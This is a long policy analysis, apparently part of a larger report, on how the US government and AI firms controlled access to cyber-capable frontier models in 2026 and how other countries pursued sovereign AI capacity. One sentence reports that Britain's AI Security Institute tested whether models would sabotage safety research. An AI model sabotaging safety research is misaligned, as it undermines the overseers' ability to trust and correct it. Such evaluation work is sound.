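The department's exemption of 26 June supports Anthropic's claim that restricting access by nationality was impractical, because it named organisations and allowed all their foreign employees to use the model. A provider can check within minutes whether an account belongs to a named company. But this test works only for listed organisations, and allied governments now wanted to be on the list.

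### The allies ask to be trusted partners

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, four days after the order. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reported that delegates raised a possible exemption with American officials, mainly Lutnick, around the opening dinner on 16 June. The exemption would restore access to American frontier models for a limited number of "trusted partners". The account rests on three unnamed diplomats, one of whom said the partners could be countries or companies, which left open the most important feature of the scheme. If countries qualified, a government could bargain for all its banks and hospitals together, whereas a list of companies would let Washington choose among them one at a time.

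European leaders made their case publicly at a lunch the next day. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that Europe and the United States use each other's technology and have connected financial systems, so safe access was in their "mutual interest". Her argument was sound for sharing defensive tools, because an attack on a European bank can quickly cause losses in New York. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wanted the technology available to all countries but said Europe also had to catch up. Emmanuel Macron, the French president and host of the summit, met Anthropic's chief executive separately.

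The Europeans largely avoided the quarrel between Trump and Anthropic, and diplomats presented the scheme to the Americans as a way to keep China behind. They had little to threaten the Americans with. Europe wanted Mythos partly to find out how dangerous it was, and Reuters noted that no European bank had yet received it. The diplomats expected no statement on the subject. The first exemptions came ten days later and went to American organisations.

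The order had been withdrawn by the time NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, but the argument about Mythos continued. Anthropic was now allowed to serve foreigners but not obliged to, and it still offered Mythos only to organisations it had selected. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reporting by Politico, describes European frustration at waiting while American agencies, including the National Security Agency, tested the model for cyber defence and digital espionage. At first, only a few countries, including Britain, had been able to evaluate it. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, said that NATO needed to adapt and that allies could use the same capabilities as their adversaries if they moved first.

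Officials kept access to frontier models largely off the formal agenda of NATO's Ankara summit. The alliance would have been a natural place to agree on access, since its members already share military secrets under common security rules. *Ankara Zirvesi'nden kısa ve net bildiri* (2026), a Turkish news report on the summit's six-point declaration, lists the use of AI alongside defence investment and support for Ukraine but describes no arrangement for sharing frontier models.

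Later reporting gives no sign that the United States adopted the scheme discussed at Evian. Stanciuc refers to wider access for allies through Project Glasswing, but Glasswing is Anthropic's programme, and it has no published criteria for countries to qualify. Citing unnamed sources, Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, that the administration was approving who received new models, though the White House called the process voluntary. Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, was again available only to American organisations at first. Anthropic said it was working with the government to add domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible". Foreign access still had to be negotiated for each model three months after the allies had asked for a general answer.

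### Britain's AI Security Institute and the September request

Britain had better access than other allies because its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release. The government set up the institute in 2023, and the leading American companies voluntarily let it examine their models. In the spring of 2026, UK AISI gave early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 simulated jobs inside an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. It also helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the June order.

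ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had not given the model to AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing. American testers did get access. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards than a public model, which is a reason both to limit who uses it and to have more specialists look for dangerous behaviour.

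On 24 September Politico reported a wider policy, under which the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Trump had met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, in New York two days before the story appeared.

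An unnamed senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, "Because they're American companies." The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of Fable 5, which both governments tested in the weeks before launch, unless the Americans started first. It is also unclear whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request. Politico wrote that the company appeared to have complied, and Anthropic declined to comment.

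Putting American systems first is a reasonable aim, because a model that finds flaws in government software creates a risk until someone fixes them, and each additional tester could leak what it learns. But keeping a model from AISI for a few weeks would reduce the risk of a leak only slightly, since AISI was already handling such models. It had also published some of the best evidence on what they could do, including the July assessment of Kimi K3 produced with its American counterpart.

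When Britain's AISI has to wait for American agencies to finish testing a model, its time to test before release depends on how long they take. If a company gives the agencies a model 30 days before others receive it, the longest period in Executive Order 14409, and they use all of that time, AISI starts on the day of release. It can still publish useful findings, but the developer can no longer fix a weakness before customers or attackers find it. If the American review takes ten days, AISI has almost three weeks. Testing in parallel avoids the delay, but British officials then learn about flaws in American models at the same time as American officials.

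The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters summary of a Telegraph report of 11 October, reported that the administration had already dropped the request. This would mean American developers could again give AISI early access without defying the White House. Neither the administration nor the two companies immediately commented, so at that point the Telegraph was the only source for the reversal.

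The reported change left open whether American agencies would still finish their own tests first. It also let developers share models with AISI without requiring them to, so British access still depended on each company's consent.

### How the United States ranked its allies

The June order gave allies no special treatment. Everyone except Americans, permanent residents and a few protected groups needed a licence, and a British minister needed the same one as a Russian intelligence officer. The exemption two weeks later made finer distinctions, but only among organisations in the United States.

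A country's standing in one part of American technology policy also did little to help it in another. Britain, France and Germany were all on BIS's list of favoured export destinations, and Britain and Japan were founding members of Pax Silica, but neither status exempted them from the order. In July the UAE won better export status for its help against Iran, but this gave it no known right to Mythos. Separate gatekeepers controlled access to chips, models and early testing, and an ally had to satisfy each one.

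Britain's experience suggests that usefulness matters more than formal alliance. Other NATO members had equally binding treaties with the United States, but few had a public laboratory that could test a frontier model and tell its developer something new. Its usefulness got Britain access earlier than most allies but did not secure its place. The reason officials gave in September was that the companies were American, so Britain could not have moved up by improving its security, its foreign policy or the quality of its work.

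A kinder interpretation is that both restrictions were brief and Washington corrected them when it saw the harm. The order lasted 18 days, and about six weeks passed between the release of Mythos 5.1 and the reported reversal on British testing. Allied pressure may have helped in the British case. The evidence for this is weaker in June, when Lutnick tied the withdrawal to Anthropic's commitments and served American organisations first.

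An ally could plan around getting each model after the United States if it knew how long it would have to wait. The administration could have set a fixed American head start, such as ten days, and named the foreign agencies that would receive each model afterwards. That would have protected American systems first and still left British testers time to report a flaw before release.

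## Choosing domestic partners for early access

The Commerce Department's exemption of 26 June 2026 let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Other Americans had to wait, just as foreigners did. Until that summer, Anthropic and OpenAI had decided for themselves which organisations got early access to their strongest models. The government then played a growing role in these decisions, under a framework it has kept private.

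### Project Glasswing

Anthropic picked its first partners for Mythos Preview without inviting applications. On 7 April 2026 it named eleven: the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple, Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom and Amazon Web Services; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Partners could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, and were expected to share what they learned with each other where they could.

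Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. After that, partners would pay $25 for every million tokens the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. A scan that read 100 million tokens and wrote 10 million would cost $3,750, which is little compared with the salary of someone who can check the results.

Within a month, most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software, for a combined total of more than 10,000. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Anthropic did not say how many flaws the partners had fixed in total, so the best evidence on repairs still comes from open-source software, where progress has been much slower.

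On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company looked for organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if somebody attacked it. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included more power, water and health care organisations, and each had to meet security requirements before it got access.

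Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the new partners, though the data company Rubrik said it was one of them. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent the previous two months lobbying for access. There was no published test for access, so a company with good contacts at Anthropic could press its case in ways that others could not.

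### Daybreak

OpenAI began a limited preview of a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, on 7 May 2026 (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*). In June it let 28 security and consulting firms, including CrowdStrike, IBM and Sophos, build its general model, GPT-5.5, into the services they sell. These firms' customers would benefit from the model without direct access to it, according to SecurityBrief UK. OpenAI also started Patch the Planet, which helps open-source maintainers repair their software. More than 30 projects had joined, including the programming language Python, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*.

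In August OpenAI divided Daybreak into two levels. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around OpenAI's general models, and Daybreak Red gives access to models trained specially for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports results from an internal test of advanced hacking requests. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them with its usual filters and 2.0 percent with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red users can get, completed 95 percent. Admitting the wrong person to Red would therefore be a much more serious mistake than admitting them to Blue.

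Both levels are open to individuals as well as organisations. Applicants have to prove their identity and confirm that they will do only authorised work, and OpenAI monitors what they do. Since 1 September individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a physical device that makes an account harder to steal.

OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that an attacker could combine, and Google issued a fix. They also found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system and three critical ones in a popular database, which they were still working with others to repair in August. OpenAI reported in June that, since March, human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings from its code-scanning product, Codex Security, as fixed, and an automatic process had marked over 500,000.

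These totals are far higher than Anthropic's for open-source software, but they do not show that OpenAI's scheme works better. They cover more than 30,000 codebases, and many of the findings may be minor. Customers were probably fixing their own code, which is faster than waiting for volunteer maintainers to fix it.

### The criteria Anthropic published in October

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic replaced much of this informal selection with an application process. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, each of which includes the Mythos models with different safeguards:

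| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and the development of attack tools | Two weeks, though reviews were taking longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | High-risk tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | None |

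Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access. New applicants must show that they are authorised to test such systems and explain what Red Team Access does not let them do. Operating critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify a company, and Anthropic expects most infrastructure companies to need only the lowest tier.

After approval, members generally still have to let Anthropic keep data on their use so that it can look for misuse, and from 15 December Defense Access will require stronger login security. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

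An independent researcher with a passport and a paid account can now apply for a kind of model that Anthropic gave to only about 50 organisations in April. The company still limits the most dangerous uses to a small group and reviews every application to join it "in collaboration with the US government."

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May 2026 but postponed it, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The administration had considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). He signed the voluntary version on 2 June, hours after Anthropic announced its larger Glasswing group.

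Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a process with four parts:

1. Officials develop a classified test of hacking ability. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, sets the score that makes a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that threshold.
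3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together select the partners that get early access.

The 30 days come before partners get access, and the order doesn't limit how long partners can then have the model before the public does. Officials share test results with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not know in advance what score its model needs to stay below.

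The order also states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing AI models. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created one anyway without a new law or an existing legal power. But the clause limits only section 3, and section 5 leaves every agency's other legal powers intact. The Commerce Department used its powers under export law against Anthropic ten days after the order.

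*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, calls this a stark contradiction of the order. The two texts are compatible, but the practical complaint is fair, because a developer that declined a voluntary request after June had reason to fear an export restriction. The head of BIS told Congress in July that such a restriction was possible.

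Organisations that want to become trusted partners have no comparable leverage. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a rejected hospital could not sue under it. The law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor warns that successful applicants may have to disclose sensitive information and agree to keep working with the government.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The government asked for a restricted release before it had finished designing the process. OpenAI showed officials its plans for GPT-5.6 and what the model could do. At their request, it began a preview on 26 June with a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

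Accounts differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI said only that it gave officials the names, while PYMNTS described the group as "approved by the administration." The difference matters because a company that only reports its list can keep a partner that officials dislike.

People on both sides of the regulation debate criticized the episode. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that limiting access departed from the pro-innovation strategy of a year earlier, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Saif Khan, who had advised the Biden administration, blamed a lack of preparation and expert staff for what he called an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

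Twelve days was also too short for partners to fix many flaws, since open-source maintainers had needed two weeks on average to patch a serious one found with Mythos Preview. Officials and partners could still have used the delay to find weaknesses in GPT-5.6's safeguards, but neither OpenAI nor the government has shown that they did.

### The reported approval of partner lists

On 17 July CNBC reported that the Trump administration had begun dictating which companies could use the newest models, a decision developers had previously made. The report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relies on two unnamed people. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, Glasswing and Daybreak would need government approval for their partner lists through a new programme called Gold Eagle.

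Gold Eagle has a different public purpose. It is the clearinghouse that the June order required, and it pools reports of software flaws, ranks them and coordinates repairs across critical infrastructure (Stanciuc, 2026, *Gold Eagle*). Sean Cairncross, the White House's cyber director, said its members included developers of open models but did not name them, according to teiss' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group*.

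A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve AI releases and that companies take part voluntarily. That does not fully rebut CNBC's report, because officials could approve a list of early users without approving the release itself. Anthropic's October rules are firmer evidence than the unnamed sources because the company openly describes the government's role. But the rules confirm a smaller role than CNBC reported, since they mention joint review only for Specialized Access. Anthropic appears to decide the other applications itself.

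### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework in time to brief companies on 4 August. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already seen a draft and sent joint comments, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The three companies asked for freedom to run A/B tests, which compare versions of a model during development, and the White House agreed.

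The White House decided not to publish its AI framework. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia among the companies that could see the details. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that it was unclear who would count as a trusted partner or whether any foreign government could qualify. In Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), industry sources said that firms officials had not briefed might stay out because they knew too little about the process.

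The confusion lasted into the autumn. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported in September that partner status was among the most sought-after privileges in corporate America, but that nobody outside the administration knew how the programme worked. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covered or whether it prevented sharing with foreign governments.

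By early December, a small security firm could look up how to qualify for Anthropic's programme but had no public guide to becoming one of the government's trusted partners.

### Who gains from early access

The June order directs CISA to help operators such as "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. Glasswing's first named partners were mostly among the world's largest technology companies, and its only named bank was JPMorganChase.

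Starting with large suppliers makes sense for security. A rural hospital mostly runs software that other companies wrote, so a supplier that fixes its product can protect thousands of hospitals, while a hospital that finds the same flaw usually has to wait for the supplier. Anthropic's test of how many people an attack could affect follows this logic. Starting with suppliers helps less with weaknesses specific to one hospital, such as a badly configured network, and does nothing for a hospital that fails to install updates.

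Security firms can fill part of this gap by running the models for customers that lack the staff. OpenAI's June programme allows this, and Anthropic has since begun accepting applications from firms to do the same. But the hospital still has to pay the firm. The order relies on existing funds, and the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service. A programme that put small operators first would probably need to subsidise these services.

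Early access also gives the chosen companies something to sell. Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were in both Glasswing and OpenAI's partner programme by the end of June. A smaller competitor could not offer customers the same models, however good its staff. Anthropic's October criteria reduced this advantage. A small testing firm can now qualify for Red Team Access if it has existed for a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. A newer firm may qualify if it has public credit for finding a recent flaw.

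Established AI developers have a separate advantage under the government's framework, because three of them commented on the draft and got it changed. A start-up that was not at the briefing may not know whether its next model will need a review. If it guesses wrong, it could lose a month just before launch, which would hurt it much more than it would hurt Google.

Secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration giving new models to the Republican National Committee before an election and refusing them to the Democratic National Committee, though it offers no evidence that anything like this has happened. Unease about the system extends beyond Trump's opponents. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" could be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's rules.

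The government can reasonably keep the test itself classified, since publishing the tasks would let developers train for them and might give attackers ideas. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping those tasks secret while publishing a simpler threshold, such as an amount of computing power, so that developers know whether to expect a review. The criteria for partners are even easier to publish. Anthropic lists the certificates, security controls and staff checks it wants, and an attacker learns little from that list.

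### When the government distrusts its own supplier

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk a few weeks before 20 March 2026, according to Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026). The company had asked for assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic.

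Axios observed in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that by June the government considered Anthropic too dangerous for government use and the company's newest models too dangerous for foreigners. Yet the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was testing Mythos. In a memorandum of 5 June, the president also told national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

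Courts have ruled both ways, under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a November 2026 analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported that month. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

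The majority has reason to worry that a supplier that can change or withdraw a model might do so during a military operation. But OpenAI and Google can also change the models they host, so this ability does not explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic. The dispute over limits on use is the more obvious difference, which makes the California court's finding of retaliation plausible.

The Pentagon could protect itself from sudden changes by running a fixed copy of a model on its own computers. Anthropic would then have little way to check whether the military was respecting any limits it had agreed to.

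## Combining domestic AI capacity with foreign cooperation

A government that runs a model on its own computers keeps its access if a foreign provider suddenly cuts off service, but it still needs chips, electricity, engineers and the model itself. Almost every country has to get some of these from abroad, so a state's choices about what to build at home and whom to work with depend on each other. For example, a ministry that replaces an American cloud service with a Chinese model running on its own Nvidia chips depends on two foreign suppliers instead of one.

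Many governments treat this choice as a question of sovereign AI, meaning national control over some part of the AI supply. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counted 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. Only a few places, such as India, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, had working programmes for all three of compute, models and data.

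### How home capacity shapes what a producer state shares

American companies have practical reasons to build data centres abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at almost $40 billion and note that power and cooling take years to arrange. They also cite an American survey in which opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in four months. A partner like the UAE, which has energy and a large investment fund, can relieve the shortages of power and money.

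Whether building data centers abroad leaves the United States with less compute depends on which inputs are scarce. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that power, capital and data are replacing chip supply as the main limits. If so, a chip in Abu Dhabi might otherwise have waited months for an American grid connection, and building abroad increases the total compute in use. But CNAS described chip production as a binding constraint in 2026. In that case, every chip sent abroad means one fewer at home, and the US government has more reason to insist that American companies operate the chips it lets go abroad.

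Requiring companies to keep a minimum share of their computing capacity at home protects the country's lead, but it also means that the domestic grid limits how much they can build abroad. Under the 2025 framework's 50 percent minimum, an American company that could power only two gigawatts at home could have had no more than four gigawatts worldwide, however much land and electricity its partners offered. The UAE's promise to finance equally large American data centres works similarly. At $40 billion a gigawatt, matching the whole five-gigawatt campus would cost about $200 billion.

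Delaying a model's release abroad also protects a lead if people at home use the time. Executive Order 14409 allows 30 days for government testing, but that time is of little use without enough skilled testers. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects officials to prolong such reviews by deliberately finishing their evaluations late. A staff shortage would also prolong them, though unintentionally, so Washington could share models sooner by hiring more testers.

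The United States also has to decide how much AI capacity it wants its partners to build. CNAS (2025) recommended helping them get useful AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for their own frontier compute. A year later, CNAS argued that even America's closest allies would not accept full dependence, and that the United States should help them build with American technology. These recommendations are compatible if partners mainly want to run models, but conflict if a partner wants to train a frontier model, because American help would then create a competitor.

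### Training a model and running one

Few countries could afford to train a frontier model. According to Epoch AI figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown 3.5-fold each year since 2020 and will pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continues. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts.

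Isambard-AI, the Bristol supercomputer at the centre of Britain's public AI capacity, draws about 5 megawatts. A frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. A training run that took three months on the frontier cluster would take six to nine years on Isambard-AI, even if its chips were equally efficient and nobody else used the machine. The power figures are rough, since they come partly from a consultancy and a blog post, but errors in them could not account for so large a gap.

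Running a model takes much less power than training one. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked chips for Kimi K3. At about two kilowatts each, they would draw roughly 130 kilowatts, so Isambard-AI's 5 megawatts could power nearly 40 such groups. This compares only electricity, and Isambard-AI's chips may not suit the model. Still, a country that could not train anything like K3 could run it for its ministries and hospitals.

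A country can also train a smaller model from scratch. CNAS lists A.X K1, which a group led by the South Korean company SK Telecom trained on up to 1,536 Nvidia H200s in about 73 days. The model has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion of them for each token. It learned from about 10 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives

6 × (33 × 10^9) × 10^13 ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations

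That is about a fiftieth of the 10^26 operations at which the 2025 framework's control on weights would have started.

Such models are well behind the frontier, but some are useful. Switzerland trained its Apertus model from scratch, and the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents. According to CNAS, it does this better than Llama Scout, from the American company Meta.

Older frontier models also quickly become easier to match. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so after three years a developer needs only about a twenty-third as much. A determined country can therefore match an old frontier model, which would be fine for translation but much less useful against an attacker with a new one.

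The table uses Woodward and Rogoyski's estimates, which they describe as orders of magnitude:

| Ability | Rough cost | Main risk it reduces | What still usually comes from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train frontier models | Billions of dollars, rising every year | Losing access to all foreign models | Chips and chipmaking machines |
| Run models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions | A supplier withdrawing a hosted model | Chips and model weights |
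| Adapt a model to a national language or field | Less than $10 million per model | Foreign companies ignoring local needs | The original model |
| Test models and train specialists | Tens of millions a year | Having to trust a supplier's claims | Access to the models |

Testing produces the least visible result of the four, but a government needs it whichever model it uses. techUK's *The UK’s defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* notes that models can behave differently in real government work than in controlled tests, and that a buyer who cannot spot these failures has to rely on the vendor. The same applies to an open model running on a domestic computer.

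### Build, buy or share, layer by layer

Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that producing every part of AI at home conflicts with how the supply chain works. A dependent state must therefore choose whether to build, buy or share each layer.

Nearly every country should buy chips rather than make them, because a new factory takes years to build and still needs foreign machines. Joint investment in chipmaking makes sense mainly for countries that already have part of the industry.

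A state can build the site for a data centre, provide the power and write the rules, but it will probably buy the equipment. Small states can share a computer, as European countries do through the EuroHPC programme. Sharing lowers the cost, but a country whose data is on a neighbour's computer depends on the neighbour's law and may have to wait for access in an emergency.

Hosted access to a frontier model is best for tasks that need one, and an open model on local machines is best for sensitive work that doesn't. Countries that share a language can split the cost of adapting an open model to it. Of the 25 projects in the CNAS index with a disclosed base model, 14 used Meta's Llama. Chinese models were largely absent before 2025 but now appear in the projects of six countries. One is the UAE, even though the US government has pressed the Emirati company G42 to remove Chinese equipment.

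Governments have to do most data collection themselves, because a foreign company has little reason to collect hospital records or legal texts in a language with few speakers. Collecting this data is also fairly cheap. Yet data projects made up only 5 percent of the new projects that CNAS found in the first half of 2026, compared with 80 percent for infrastructure.

A state should develop AI specialists and testing capacity at home and share the results with allies. The United States has become less attractive to foreign specialists. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a Stanford finding that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there fell by 89 percent between 2017 and 2025. This gives other countries a better chance of keeping their own specialists, if they can provide the computing power those specialists need.

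*Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) proposes that states outside the two producers coordinate, with each specialising in part of the supply. The group could afford more than any member alone, but each member would depend on several partners, and the group would still have to buy whatever none of them made, especially the most advanced AI chips. Specialisation is safest when members can replace one another, for example if three of them run data centres and can take over each other's work.

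A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, told Axios that governments had reached a similar compromise with the United States. They would use American technology where they could and "build around what we can't."

### What the Sovereign AI Index counts

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) is the most systematic record of what governments are building. It covers countries other than the United States and China. To be included, a project must have:

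- a documented government commitment and a real contribution, such as money, land or computing time;
- an explicit aim of strengthening domestic AI in the national interest;
- public support of at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for models and data, or signs of similar scale if the budget is secret;
- a start or announcement date no earlier than December 2022.

CNAS counts infrastructure only if it is in the country or region concerned. It excludes contracts that just buy ready-made AI services, so a government that relies entirely on an American model over the internet is not counted.

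In the August 2026 version, 59 percent of the 184 projects involved infrastructure, 32 percent models and 9 percent data. Among national infrastructure and model projects, 63 percent disclosed at least one foreign partner. Four-fifths of the projects with a disclosed foreign partner involved an American company, so American companies took part in about half of all national infrastructure and model projects.

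The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent between April and August. This share can overstate independence because CNAS counts chipmakers and the developers of base models as partners only if the project names them, though it doesn't require a formal partnership. For example, the index lists only Spanish and European partners for 1HealthAI, a planned Spanish computing centre, but does not specify who will make its chips. CNAS finds it hard to imagine a computing project outside China being wholly independent of American technology in the near term.

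The number of partners also does not measure how much power each one has. The index records Meta and a cloud company in the same way, although Meta cannot take Llama back from a ministry that has downloaded it and a cloud company can end its service.

Investment is much more concentrated in a few countries than the projects are. The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed investment, and 40 percent of the countries have only one project. The investment totals include both announced plans and money already spent. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a summary of a 2026 workshop, warns that many national efforts lack clear funding and technical expertise.

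### Britain, the European Union, India and Japan

| | What it keeps under its own control | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| **United Kingdom** | Public computers, model testing, some national models | American frontier models, foreign chips |
| **European Union** | Its own rules, shared supercomputers, a serious model developer in Mistral | Imported AI chips, expensive electricity, American frontier models |
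| **India** | Models in Indian languages, public digital services, national data | Foreign chips and some foreign capital |
| **Japan** | Selected domestic models and compute, part of the chip industry | Global supply chains, foreign AI chips |

**Britain** is strongest in testing. It has no frontier developer of its own, because Google DeepMind, though founded in London, belongs to the American company Alphabet. The government committed £2 billion to expanding public compute and increased capacity about tenfold in a year. It also plans a £750 million supercomputer for 2030.

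Some of Britain's other projects are small. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan by the British company Cosine to train a model called Lumen Sovereign on Isambard-AI, with supporters including BT, HSBC and BAE. On 2 December 2026 the government awarded the first contracts, worth £5.1 million, under a new scheme for British AI companies. According to *U.K. Awards First Sovereign AI Contracts Worth £5.1 Million* (EconoTimes, 2026), £2 million of this is for reducing the cost of running models on British infrastructure. This is a sensible goal because Britain will run many more models than it trains.

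British policy treats cooperation as part of national capacity. Chatham House describes a government plan for three tiers of compute: public, private within Britain, and abroad through partners. According to EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026), the council's advice, published in October, defined AI sovereignty in terms of having enough influence and asked for trusted access to leading models. This definition is realistic, but influence is hard to measure, so ministers could keep claiming to have it until they lost access to those models.

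**The European Union** has the most ambitious plan of the four. Its InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion and start four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Even five together would have fewer chips than Colossus 2, a single American site with about 550,000. European industry also pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry.

Mistral, the French developer, is building on a smaller scale. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company had borrowed $830 million for a data centre near Paris with 44 megawatts of capacity, almost nine times what Isambard-AI draws. No American bank took part in the loan, but all 13,800 chips come from Nvidia. Europe would own the building and the models but would still need US approval for its next order of chips if export rules tightened.

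**India** has more projects in the index than any other country, with 11, and concentrates on getting models into use. The government supports Sarvam, a family of models trained on Indian languages, and public health and education services use them. India has also accepted a UAE-financed supercomputer that runs on American chips. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, concludes from the Indian and Emirati cases that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries, but that they need not simply depend on the United States or China. India's approach gives it good models for its own languages but less protection against sophisticated cyberattacks, because defending against them may require a frontier model.

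**Japan** has disclosed far more investment than most countries, but the results are less clear. Woodward and Rogoyski describe its approach as targeted fallback capacity within global supply chains. In April 2026, Japan approved another $4 billion for the chipmaker Rapidus, according to a Reuters report cited in Stanford HAI's *Sovereignty for Sale*. The spending does not yet give Japan a replacement for Nvidia, but if Rapidus succeeds, Japan will have both a fallback for itself and something other countries want to buy.

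The UAE has taken nearly the opposite approach to Britain's. It has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and its campus already has 40 times the power of Isambard-AI. In return for the chips, it has given Washington much more say over who may use its data centres, while Britain has made fewer promises about its far smaller supply of compute.

### When a domestic fallback is worth its cost

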